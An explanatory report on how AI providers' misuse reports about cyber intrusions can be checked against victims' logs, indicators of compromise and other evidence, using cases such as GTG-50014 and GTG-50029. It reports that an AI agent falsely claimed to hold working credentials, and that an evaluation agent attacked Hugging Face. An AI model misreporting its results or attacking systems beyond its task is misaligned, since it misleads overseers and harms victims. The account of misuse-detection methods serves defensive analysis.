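# Checking AI companies' reports of misuse in cyber intrusions against incident responders, governments and courts

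## What AI companies report about intrusions, and who else could know

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model for customers and can see how their accounts use it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are AI providers, and all four publish reports about people who used AI for crime, espionage or propaganda. A misuse report is the provider's own account of who the users seemed to be, what they asked the model to do, whom they attacked and how the provider responded. Some cases are scams or networks of fake social media accounts. Others are intrusions, in which somebody enters an organisation's computer systems without permission, usually to steal data or to spy.

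These reports are hard to check because the provider is often the only party that has read the exchange between the attacker and the model, and it decides which cases to publish and how much evidence to show. But other people hold evidence about the same events, and a reader can compare parts of the provider's account with that evidence.

The reports go back less than three years. Anthropic's report for March 2025, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), covered an influence-for-hire business and some smaller fraud and hacking projects. Its August report, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), led with a data thief who used an AI agent to do much of the breaking in. A November 2025 report described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September 2026 with cases from the nine months to August.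 OpenAI has published case studies since early 2024, and those in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence. Google's series began with an analysis in January 2025 and continued from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) to a November 2026 edition. Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) in February 2024 and followed it with *AI as tradecraft* (2026) in March 2026.

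### From a flagged conversation to a published case

Detection begins with classifiers, programs that check a user's request and the model's reply for signs of harm. Attackers can split a job into requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic also uses techniques that condense large volumes of conversation into patterns for its analysts. It named two, Clio and hierarchical summarization, in the March 2025 report.

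An AI company's findings can also depend on outside tips. In August 2025 Anthropic described many accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. It had discovered those accounts through recent public reporting, then found more by privately exchanging intelligence with partners. Agreement between its findings and the earlier public reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

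Once analysts link a set of accounts to misuse, the provider closes them. After the extortion case of August 2025, Anthropic also began building a classifier for that kind of activity, added another detection method and passed technical details to partners. A ban ends the user's access to one company's models, but the attacker keeps any servers, stolen passwords and accounts with other AI companies.

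AI providers see only part of the misuse of their models. One French-speaking hacktivist in the September 2026 report used stolen API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense, and Anthropic explained that this mixed the attacker's traffic with the owner's. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers also spread their work over several companies' models. Some business customers can now keep their conversations from the provider. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, described a trial that opened on 23 November 2026, in which the customer's own security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back, while Anthropic receives only metadata. If somebody misuses one of those accounts, Anthropic's public report would presumably depend on what the customer chose to share.

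Published case studies follow a fairly fixed pattern. The provider first labels the activity cluster, a set of operations that analysts have linked but that may not all be the work of one person or gang. Anthropic's labels begin with GTG, for Generative Threat Group. The provider then describes the user and the targets, goes through the attack stage by stage with the AI's part in each, and ends with the countermeasures. It often adds a list of technical traces.

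The extortion case, GTG-2002, is a good example. Anthropic wrote that a criminal used Claude Code, its coding agent, to scan thousands of remote-login gateways, harvest passwords, sort the stolen files and draft ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. It counted at least 17 organisations as "potentially" affected and described victims by type, including a defence contractor and healthcare providers. The ransom note and attack summaries it published were labelled as simulations, so an investigator with a real ransom note would have had no original text to compare it with.

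### The other parties with evidence

The break-in happened on the victim's machines, so the victim has the network logs, sign-in records and altered files, whether or not the attacker used AI. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, and some never notice the theft.

Many victims hire an incident-response firm, such as Mandiant or CrowdStrike, to investigate from inside the affected systems. These firms later publish some of what they learned, usually without naming the client. Sometimes they also learn how the attacker set up the AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud infrastructure, deployed a group of AI agents and collected thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers could describe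 the agents' instructions, under which the AI ran the scanning, fixed its own errors and rotated addresses without human intervention.

Outside researchers work from public material, malware samples and servers that attackers leave unprotected, because they don't have the victim's logs or the provider's account records. The security company Acronis documented an operator who had connected more than ten AI models to scanning and break-in tools and handed out tasks over the chat apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Unless one company ran all of those models, no provider could have seen the whole operation from its own accounts.

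Two kinds of government body may have information about intrusions. A national CERT (computer emergency response team) warns of attacks and helps victims, while intelligence agencies may know the attackers from spying on them. Neither publishes everything it knows, and a government document mentioned alongside a company's report may not be about the intrusions. In the week of Anthropic's September 2026 report, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI) issued a joint advisory, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentioned alongside the report. The advisory accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models by harvesting their outputs. From that description, it relates to a separate chapter of Anthropic's report, not to the intrusions.

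Unlike the rest, police and courts have the power to seize a suspect's devices, order a company to hand over account records and link an online alias to a legal name. But they are slow and depend on having a suspect within reach.

Google has more than one of these roles because it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research. A claim in it may be based on a victim's logs, a user's prompts or both, and the reader has to check which.

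### Six claims in one case

In September 2026 Anthropic described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One affiliate broke into a software company, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and then extracted more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 corporate cloud environments in about 34 hours. AI agents, Anthropic added, did nearly all of the work. That reads as a single story, but it contains several claims, and a reader could accept some and doubt others. A typical report makes up to six:

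1. An intrusion happened. Somebody entered a particular system or took particular data.
2. Particular infrastructure or tools belong to it. The provider links certain servers, domains or malware to the intrusion, and may publish them as indicators of compromise. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a file, that defenders can search for in their own logs.
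3. A named actor did it. This is attribution, a judgement about which person, group or state carried out the operation.
4. The actor used AI.
5. The AI did a stated share of the work. "Nearly all" is one such statement, called an autonomy claim because it concerns how much the AI did without human direction.
6. The AI made a difference to the result. The usual word is uplift: how much more the attacker achieved with AI than the same attacker would have achieved without it.

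A victim may be able to confirm only some of the claims in a provider's report. Suppose a provider reports that a gang from a certain country used its model to steal data from a hospital, that the model carried out 80 per cent of the steps, and that the theft took a night instead of a month. The provider also publishes one internet address. The hospital searches its logs and finds that a connection from that address copied the patient database on the date in question. This confirms the intrusion and ties the address to it. But the logs contain only commands that arrived from a server, and a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent could have sent them. The hospital cannot tell who the gang is, whether it used AI, where the 80 per cent figure comes from or how long the theft would have taken by hand. If police later arrest the man who rented the server, the attribution becomes stronger, but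 the provider is still the only source for the 80 per cent figure.

Corroboration is evidence from another source that supports a specific claim, and it is worth little unless we know which claim. It must also be independent, meaning that the other source gathered its evidence without relying on the source it is supposed to confirm. The hospital's evidence passes this test reasonably well. The hospital went looking because of the provider's tip, but its machines had recorded those log entries before the provider called. A newspaper article that summarises the provider's report fails the test, however many newspapers carry it. So does any other circular reporting, where several apparent confirmations go back to one original source.

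Providers do not always make all six claims. In March 2025, Anthropic described one user who was building tools to break into security cameras and another who was developing malware beyond their own skill. It said it had not confirmed any real-world use in either case, so it was claiming that the users had used AI but not that an intrusion had occurred.

Users' statements to a model are also weaker evidence than their actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian influence operation whose operators wrote up their successes in ChatGPT. The case involved no intrusion, but it raises the same problem. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* recounts that OpenAI could not corroborate all of those successes, and that it found the operators asking the model for incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Criminals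 have similar reasons to boast. When the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed control of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, Anthropic was careful to present this as the operators' claim.

Attributions vary in certainty and detail. In a case labelled GTG-10007, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese-speaking operators were "likely" living in the city of Changsha, identified two of them as undergraduates, and noted that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. It called the operation espionage and said some of the material collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it named no agency as the sponsor. A reader could accept that the operators included students and still doubt that a government directed them. In another case, Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" about a known Russian group, which does not show how much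 of the judgement came from its own evidence.

Uplift is the hardest of the six to test, since nobody can watch the same attacker do the same job without AI. Anthropic tries to measure it by speed, scale and depth, and its experienced guess is that several of the 2026 campaigns it reported would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a more modest effect, in which attackers added AI to their existing routines to work faster and make fewer errors. Both kinds of attacker may well exist, and evidence that an attacker used AI is not enough to tell which kind they are.

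### Which cases get published

A provider picks its case studies from a larger body of misuse that outsiders never see. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel activity it had found. But in March 2025 it had called its examples representative of broader patterns, and that August it suggested that they probably reflected behaviour across all the leading AI models.

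The difference affects how to read any proportion in these reports. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that AI had directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations it described. Because it had picked those operations for being remarkable, that proportion can't be used to estimate what attackers in general do with AI. Six months earlier, Microsoft had described the activity it observed more generally. It found that most malicious use of AI was to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the targets and decided what to deploy. It had seen experiments with AI agents, but not at scale.

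Some of the gap may also reflect change over time. In its September 2026 tracker, Google had not yet seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets, according to Help Net Security. By November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* described attackers whose AI scans software updates, identifies the flaw each one repaired and builds an attack on it without human involvement. That short notice also advertises Google's security products, which is a reason to check the full report for evidence. Hindustan Times's *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying that attackers still mostly go after known, unrepaired flaws, only much faster and in greater numbers.

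Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because a provider can only choose among the cases it caught. An attacker who stayed below the classifiers' thresholds, or ran a model on their own hardware, does not appear in any provider's misuse report.

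## What an AI company's account records show and what a victim's logs show

An attack run through an AI model leaves traces with both the model's provider and the victim. Account telemetry is the provider's record of who opened the account, how they connected and what passed between them and the model. Victim-side telemetry includes network and sign-in logs, security alerts and the files that the attacker changed or left behind. The two overlap where a command written by the model reaches the victim's machine. Checking a misuse report properly means comparing both sets of records at that point, but very few outsiders see both.

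### The fields in each record

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the data the company collects from consumer accounts, including the user's name, email address, phone number and payment details, everything they type or upload, and the model's replies. Anthropic also receives the user's IP address, a location derived from it, device type, time zone and access times. The policy does not cover data that Anthropic processes for business customers. If a criminal reaches Claude through another company's app, that company may be the only one that knows who signed up. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

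Victims' records vary more because each organisation chooses what to log. The table shows how well typical fields can support each of the six claims that a misuse report can contain. "Direct" means a genuine record could confirm the claim by itself, and "partial" means it would need other evidence.

| Held by | Field | Intrusion | Infrastructure or tools | Named actor | AI used | AI's share | Uplift |
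|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Name, email, phone number, payment details | – | – | partial | – | – | – |
| Provider | Connecting address, device, time zone | – | partial | partial | – | – | – |
| Provider | Times and rate of requests | partial | – | – | partial | partial | partial |
| Provider | Prompts and uploaded files | partial | partial | partial | direct | partial | partial |
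| Provider | Model's replies, including commands and code | – | partial | – | direct | partial | partial |
| Provider | Output of commands, sent back to the model | partial | partial | – | direct | partial | – |
| Provider | Classifier labels and scores | – | – | – | partial | – | – |
| Victim | Network and domain look-up logs | partial | direct | – | partial | – | – |
| Victim | Sign-in and cloud activity logs | direct | direct | partial | partial | – | – |
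| Victim | Security alerts and command histories | direct | partial | – | partial | partial | – |
| Victim | Malware and scripts left behind | direct | direct | partial | partial | – | – |
| Victim | Altered files and new user accounts | direct | partial | – | – | – | – |
| Victim | Logs of AI models in the victim's own cloud account | partial | – | – | direct | partial | – |

Neither the company's account records nor the victim's logs can establish how much the model added to what the attacker could already do, but the prompts in the account records give some evidence. Someone who has to ask the model what a basic error message means probably could not have written the tool alone.

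### What the provider can see of a break-in

An AI agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, and a program on the user's side, such as Claude Code, runs it. The program sends the output to the model with the next request, so the model can choose the next step. Both the command and its output pass through the provider's servers, so if a command lists the files on a hospital's server, the provider receives the file names.

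But the provider gets only what the program sends back, which may be one line from a script that ran for six hours. The attacker can also copy a working password out of the conversation and use it from another machine. The provider then can't tell who used the password or whether it still worked the next morning. Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". It said only that evidence suggested the attackers had handed their access to other teams.

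Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They found that 574 of the users (69 per cent) had used the model to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network. The team had picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all banned users. For a typical account in this set, the provider has good evidence that somebody wrote malware but would need a victim's logs to learn whether anybody used it.

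Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They added the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the impact, rather than multiplying such factors as traditional risk formulas do. Working malware with no known victim can therefore score highly, whereas multiplying would give it a zero. This is useful for deciding which accounts need attention, but it also means that a high score is not evidence of an intrusion. They caution that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

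The provider's records also expire. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, a help page for business customers, the company normally deletes prompts and replies sent through its programming interface within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. After two years, an investigator could therefore find the scores but not the conversation.

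Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system for these customers that checks for misuse across many requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is stricter for the company's most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it requires 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models, even for customers who had opted out, because espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. If the customer uses the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with that host. The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the new rule does not cover.

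### What the victim can see of an AI

The victim's logs usually record a command's time, source address and user name, but not who or what wrote it. If the attacker's AI agent runs on the attacker's own computer, its exchanges with the AI company don't pass through the victim's network and leave no trace there.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, learned more about its attack than most victims do. It was broken into in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company concluded from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent had run the entire attack. But it did not know which model the agent used, or whether an AI company hosted the model or the attacker ran it on their own hardware. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's own, running as part of a model evaluation.

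Hugging Face also had evidence that most victims lack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline. According to that timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox, a separate computing environment where the agent had run its programs, and then compared them with its own platform logs. The sandbox logs are attacker-side evidence, which is material from the attacker's servers, tools or devices. A company with only its own logs would have found it harder to recognise an agent, so other victims may not be able to do the same.

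More often, investigators have to infer AI use from small signs. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, studied an attack of 28 November 2025 on an organisation's Amazon cloud account. The attacker found a working credential in public storage and rewrote an existing program in the account so that it created a new key for an administrator. The two researchers, who work at the security company Sysdig, saw several signs of a language model:

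- The attacker's code had comments and thorough error handling. Careful programmers write like this too, and attackers copy code from the internet. Even if a model did write it, a person may have run the attack. The comments were in Serbian, which the researchers took as a likely clue to the attacker's origin, but a model will write comments in any language the user asks for.
- The attacker went from stolen credential to administrator key in eight minutes. A prepared script can be just as fast. In this case the attacker rewrote the program three times and changed the target after picking a user who lacked the right permissions, which looks less like a fixed script.
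- The attacker tried account numbers from outside the organisation, two of them just ascending and descending digits, and a script tried to download code from an Anthropic repository that does not exist. Models are known for inventing such details, so this is probably the best evidence of the four. But people also leave placeholders in example code, and others copy them.
- One session was named "claude-session". The attacker chose that name and could have chosen any other. They were also stealing access to Claude in the same account, so the name may refer to what they were stealing and not to how they worked.

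Together these signs make it likely that the attacker had help from a model. They are weak evidence of how much help, because one AI-written script could account for several of them.

The logs also recorded calls to nine models from five companies through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running its own and other companies' models. These calls are much stronger evidence of AI use than the style of the code. But the victim had not turned on prompt logging, and the attacker had checked this before calling the models, so Brucato and Clark could not see what the attacker used them for. The attacker may only have been testing access they meant to sell. In an ordinary office network, a connection to an AI company proves even less, because staff and everyday software connect to AI companies all day and encryption hides what they send.

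Some malware contains prompts for AI models. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that looks for AI command-line tools installed on the victim's machine and gives them prewritten instructions to search for configuration files. Other malware queries a model over the internet as it runs. An analyst who recovers such a prompt can see what the attacker wanted from the model at that step, but needs further logs to show that the model answered. The attacker may not have used AI in the rest of the operation.

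Request speed is weak evidence that an attacker used a language model, because network scanners sent thousands of requests a minute long before language models existed. The attacker's reaction to failure is better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, and that the company was struck by how quickly language-model agents can switch to another approach when one fails. If thousands of attempts each respond to the previous error message, a simple scanner is an unlikely explanation. This pattern does not identify the model or rule out a person stepping in occasionally.

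### Matching the two records

If a provider and a victim agreed to compare their records, they would probably start with the timestamps, after converting both sets of logs to one time zone and correcting any clock errors. In a live agent session, each command should reach the victim after the model writes it and before the output returns to the model. On a server that strangers scan all day, a single match is weak evidence, but forty commands in the same order, with the same gaps between them, would be very hard to explain as chance.

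This fails if the attacker ran a script a week after the model wrote it, or if one side has deleted its logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while a standard policy keeps logs for 90 days. A victim who discovered such an intrusion on day 393 would have lost the logs from the first 303 days, including those of the break-in. The AI company would also have deleted any unflagged conversations from that period. Some attackers wipe logs themselves, and others hide in routers and similar devices, which Kutscher says typically lack the security monitoring found on ordinary computers.

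The provider also records the IP address from which the attacker contacts the model, and the victim records the one from which the commands arrive. These are the same only if the attacker uses the same machine, or the same exit to the internet, for both. A VPN or proxy, which passes traffic through another computer, is enough to make them differ. In the Amazon case, the attacker changed address with every request. Unrelated users' addresses sometimes match too, because many customers can share one VPN exit and a cloud host can give the same address to different customers within a day. An address should therefore count as evidence only together with a time.

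Domains can be more distinctive. The provider may see a user register a domain and build a fake login page on it, while the victim's logs show an employee visiting that page. But if the attacker sends stolen data through a public service that millions of people use, a match on that service's domain is useless. The Hugging Face intruder used public services to control its tools.

A file hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the provider and the victim have the same file, their hashes will match. Often, however, the provider has only the source code and the victim has the compiled program, which has a different hash. Any small change to the file also produces a new hash. One espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Most published indicator lists consist of addresses, domains and hashes.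 Outsiders can search for these indicators but can seldom trace them to a conversation.

Stolen credentials are usually better for matching. A long access token belongs to one victim, and nobody types it by accident. If it appears in a conversation, the victim can check whether it was genuine and when somebody used it. The parties can compare hashes of the token instead of exchanging it. The two sides of the Hugging Face case were matched in roughly this way. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, after an internal investigation, asked for credentials to be revoked, and learned that it was responsible for the attack when it heard that they already had been. OpenAI was investigating its own agents, which would have been easier than finding an outside customer who was hiding.

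Even a credential can be misleading evidence, because several thieves may have the same one. The key in the Amazon case was in public storage, where anyone could have found it.

The last thing to compare is distinctive code, such as a script with an odd variable name, a spelling mistake or an unusual comment. If a victim finds such a script, the provider can search its conversations for the same text. If the model wrote that text shortly before it appeared on the victim's machine, the match supports both the claim that the attacker used AI and the link to this account. Common code doesn't help, because models give many users nearly identical answers and attackers rely heavily on open-source tools.

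A failed search of an AI company's account records proves little, because the attacker may have used another company's model for that part of the work or run one on their own computer. For example, the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report had agents vet findings from several AI models.

A good match between the provider's records and the victim's logs could also test a claim about how much the model did on its own. If the victim's logs contain 1,000 commands from the attacker, and 700 of them appear in the provider's records as the model's work, then a person, a script or another company's model must have produced the other 300. The model's independent share would be at most 70 per cent, and could be lower because a human may have dictated some of the 700 one by one. The provider would have to read the prompts to find out. It could not count the other 300 without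 the victim's logs.

### Stolen keys and GTG-50029

Anthropic calls the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, this one person attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker stole data that included party donor and member records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and used other people's API keys throughout the month-long campaign.

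The attacker wrote a scanner that searched public containers (packaged software that developers share online) for keys left inside by mistake. The scanner tested each key, and a proxy on the attacker's side then rotated requests among the ones that worked.

This makes the account records harder to interpret in two ways. Each account now contains the work of at least two users, but the name, email address and payment card belong to the innocent owner. The attacker's work is also scattered over several accounts, so an analyst who reads one sees only fragments of the campaign. If an owner had arranged for the provider to keep no content, there might be no text to read from that account.

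An analyst can try to separate the two users. The owner's software probably connects from familiar addresses and does the same kind of task every day, while the attacker writes in French about political websites. The same target names or standing instructions may also appear under several keys and link them. Anthropic published addresses that it attributed to this attacker, so it evidently separated some of the activity. Separating the users is harder if the owner is, for example, a security company that tests websites, because its ordinary requests would look much like an attack.

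Other cases also show how a stolen AI key can mislead investigators. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If the retailer's investigators had traced the attack to that key, they would have found another victim. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them. Anthropic lists concealing the attacker as one benefit of stealing a key, along with resale value and free computing.

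Before naming a suspect from sign-up data, a provider should therefore establish that the suspect controlled the account at the time of the attack. A sudden change in addresses or working hours, or an owner's report of a bill they can't explain, is a warning sign that someone else may have been using the account.

### False reports of success

Account records also sometimes contain an AI agent's false reports of success. In the 2025 espionage case, for example, Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work. If an analyst believes such a report, the provider counts a break-in that never happened and credits the AI with work it did not do. A mistake in the summary of an account will also end up in any statistics built from that summary.

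An analyst first reads the output that came back from the command and ignores what the model said about its success. If the model wrote that it had administrator access but the output reads "access denied", the model was wrong. If the output does look like success, the analyst still has to work out which machine produced it. GTG-50029 had Claude build a test environment while developing an attack on WordPress, a common website system. The attack later worked against at least four real sites. A transcript of the test would look much like a transcript of a break-in. The target may also have been a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers.

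Some attackers plant code that makes the target machine contact a server they control. This contact, known as a callback, shows that the code ran on some machine. If the callback appears in the attacker's conversation with the AI, the provider can use it as evidence that the code ran on the target, as long as it came from the target's address and not from the attacker's own test machine.

The most reliable check is to ask the victim. The provider could give the victim a date and a user name but withhold the order of the commands, so that the victim has to find the order in its own logs and can't simply repeat what it was told. The provider could then publish how many organisations the attacker tried to enter, how many it seemed to have entered according to the command output, and how many of those had confirmed it from their own logs.

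## What published technical indicators can prove

Outsiders who want to check a misuse report usually have little more than the list of indicators published with it. Companies publish these lists mainly to help other organisations find and block the same attacker. A security team loads the list into the system that stores its logs, searches the logs it still has for earlier contact, and sets an alert or a block for future contact.

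The team then has to explain any match. An analyst checks which machine was involved, which side opened the connection, how much data moved and what else happened on that machine in the same hour. If somebody at a listed address tried three passwords and failed, that was only an attempt. If they signed in, created a new administrator account and copied a database, it was almost certainly an intrusion, and the analyst would probably have concluded that without the list.

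### Kinds of indicator

Some indicators can be used to detect an attacker for years, while others stop working within days. They also differ in how specific they are, or how unlikely an uninvolved organisation is to match them. The table ranks five common kinds from 1 (best) to 5. The ranking is rough because a careless attacker may keep one address for a year.

| Indicator | How long it stays useful | How specific it is | What goes wrong |
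|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 4 | 4 | The attacker moves on, or shares the address with other people |
| Domain | 3 | 2 | The attacker registers a new one, or uses a public service's domain |
| File hash | 5 | 1 | Any change to the file gives a new hash |
| Tool | 2 | 3 | Other attackers use the same tool |
| Behaviour | 1 | 5 | Other attackers, researchers and administrators do the same things |

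Ranking indicators by how well they help block future intrusions gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by how well they help check past ones. A hash identifies one exact file, so it soon stops helping to block a group like GTG-20006, the suspected Russian spies whose AI agents kept rebuilding their malware. But the old hash can still match an old copy on a victim's disk, so it remains useful for checking a past intrusion.

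Both the addresses and the tools used in an intrusion can leave the attacker's identity unclear. Recorded Future's *TAG-144’s Persistent Grip on South American Organizations* (2025) describes a group that mainly attacks the Colombian government. Some of its addresses belong to ordinary Colombian internet providers, and its domains use services that let the owner point a name at a new address at any time. Its remote-control programs are open-source or pirated, so a victim who finds one can't conclude that this group put it there.

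Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, IMDA, issued an advisory about GRIDTIDE, a program that reads the attacker's commands from a cell in a Google Sheets spreadsheet. Nearly every office contacts Google, so traffic to its domain doesn't help identify GRIDTIDE. The spreadsheet's identifier would be a very specific indicator, but the program stores it in an encrypted configuration, and network logs would not normally record it.

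### How many matches are false

This example uses invented numbers to show how a shared address can mislead. Suppose an AI company publishes the address of a commercial VPN server that an attacker shared with many ordinary customers, and 10,000 organisations search their logs for it. Thirty of them are real victims. Twenty-four of those find the address, while the other six have deleted their logs or were attacked from another address. Of the 9,970 organisations that the attacker did not attack, 2 per cent also find it because a member of staff or a customer used the same VPN. That makes about 199 false hits out of 223.

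Chance that an organisation with a hit is a victim = 24 / (24 + 199) ≈ 11%

Before the search, each organisation had a 0.3 per cent chance of being a victim. A hit raises that chance about 36 times, to roughly 11 per cent, so it is still probably a false alarm. If a newspaper reported that all 223 organisations with hits had found traces of the attacker, it would be wrong about 199 of them. Finding nothing makes it very unlikely that an organisation was a victim but doesn't rule it out, since six of the 9,777 without a hit were victims.

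Dates make a hit much stronger evidence. Suppose the AI company adds that the attacker used the address on two particular days. If only 0.02 per cent of the uninvolved organisations had any contact with it on those days, there would be about two false hits. If all 24 genuine hits also fall on those days, an organisation with a hit then has a 92 per cent chance of being a victim.

A match is also much stronger evidence at an organisation that received a private warning than at one that copied the list from a website. Suppose instead that the company privately warns 100 organisations whose names came up in the attacker's conversations, and that all 30 victims are among them. The same undated address then produces 24 genuine hits but only one or two false ones, because far fewer uninvolved organisations are looking for it.

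A genuine match with a published indicator confirms only that an intrusion happened or that a particular server was involved, but not whether an AI sent the commands. Such matches give only indirect support to a provider's claim that the AI did nearly all of the work, by showing that the provider was right about something else.

A match is also weak evidence of who the attacker was, because criminals share, resell and steal servers. Analysts have often relied on behaviour instead, treating careful work with custom tools as a sign that a state was responsible. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a team. If that is right, behaviour, the longest-lasting kind of indicator, has become less useful for attribution.

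### The lists for GTG-50014

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains indicators for most of its hacking cases, including that of the group behind the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. Its November 2025 report contains none, and analysts cited by The Express Tribune saw this as an obstacle to independent verification.

The case of GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, shows how such lists can be useful. Anthropic gives the most detail about a French speaker who went by MeowSHA, frkoo and blazespider. Using ten rented Amazon servers, frkoo ran a program that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The program tested what it found and posted the working passwords and keys to a Telegram group. A second program collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, where developers store code.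 According to Anthropic, most of the confirmed breaches it associates with frkoo began with credentials from these two sources.

For this case, the report lists exit addresses, Telegram group identifiers and the places where the attackers sent stolen data. Its text also gives a domain and the name of a Telegram bot. An outsider would have to use each type of indicator differently.

An exit address is the address from which a connection appears to come to the computer receiving it. An attacker may reach Claude from one address and the victim from another, so a company that searches for an address and finds no match needs to know which of the two it searched for before it treats the result as reassuring.

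Most victims can't search for a Telegram group identifier, because encryption hides it and the network log shows only that a machine contacted Telegram. But if the attacker leaves a script behind, an investigator can look for the identifier in the code. Telegram could also look up who ran the group.

The domain, policenationale[.]cc, imitates the French national police (the brackets stop readers from opening it by accident). Anthropic believes that frkoo used the name as branding for a shop selling stolen payment cards, which customers reached through the bot, @Soraki_Bot. The companies that frkoo robbed would have had little reason to visit the shop, so they are unlikely to find the domain in their logs. It is more useful to outside researchers, who can look up when somebody registered it and search for archived copies of the site without Anthropic's help. An archived card shop from the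 right months would confirm Anthropic's account of the shop, but it would not show that Claude helped to build it.

The list of places that received stolen data has gaps for a different reason. Anthropic counted six ways the group moved data out, including collecting it inside the victim's own cloud account and requesting it in bulk through the victim's normal API. Neither of these requires an attacker's storage server, so a victim would have to look for unusual activity under a valid key.

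frkoo was also careless. Anthropic found that frkoo had exposed a server address and several bot tokens, the passwords that control a Telegram bot, and had uploaded something to a public text-sharing site from inside a victim's systems. These mistakes are probably the best leads in the case. An incident-response firm that had recovered a script containing one of those tokens could compare it with Anthropic's copy, and a chance match would be practically impossible.

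A match with frkoo's tools would not confirm the other breaches under the same label. Anthropic says that the affiliates seemed to have their own tools and working methods, and that it grouped them because their approaches and aims were similar. It attributed the theft from roughly 200 customers of a software company to "another affiliate", so finding frkoo's address in a company's logs would not be evidence about that theft.

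The name ShinyHunters doesn't identify anyone either. Krebs on Security (2025) called the group "amorphous" and English-speaking, while Anthropic's best-documented suspect speaks French. According to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, the group has outlasted arrests and its founders' convictions, so the people using the name have presumably changed. *France issues press statement about arrest of ShinyHunters members* (Dissent, 2025) shows a French connection, reproducing a Paris prosecutor's announcement of four arrests in June 2025. But the arrests came months before the period Anthropic covered, and nothing in the announcement identifies frkoo.

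### Looking for the unnamed victims

Anthropic described the victims of GTG-50014 without naming them. Attackers took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and put the data on a public website to force a payment. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. The other victims included an energy company, a nonprofit, a French retail chain and a software company with thousands of affected customers.

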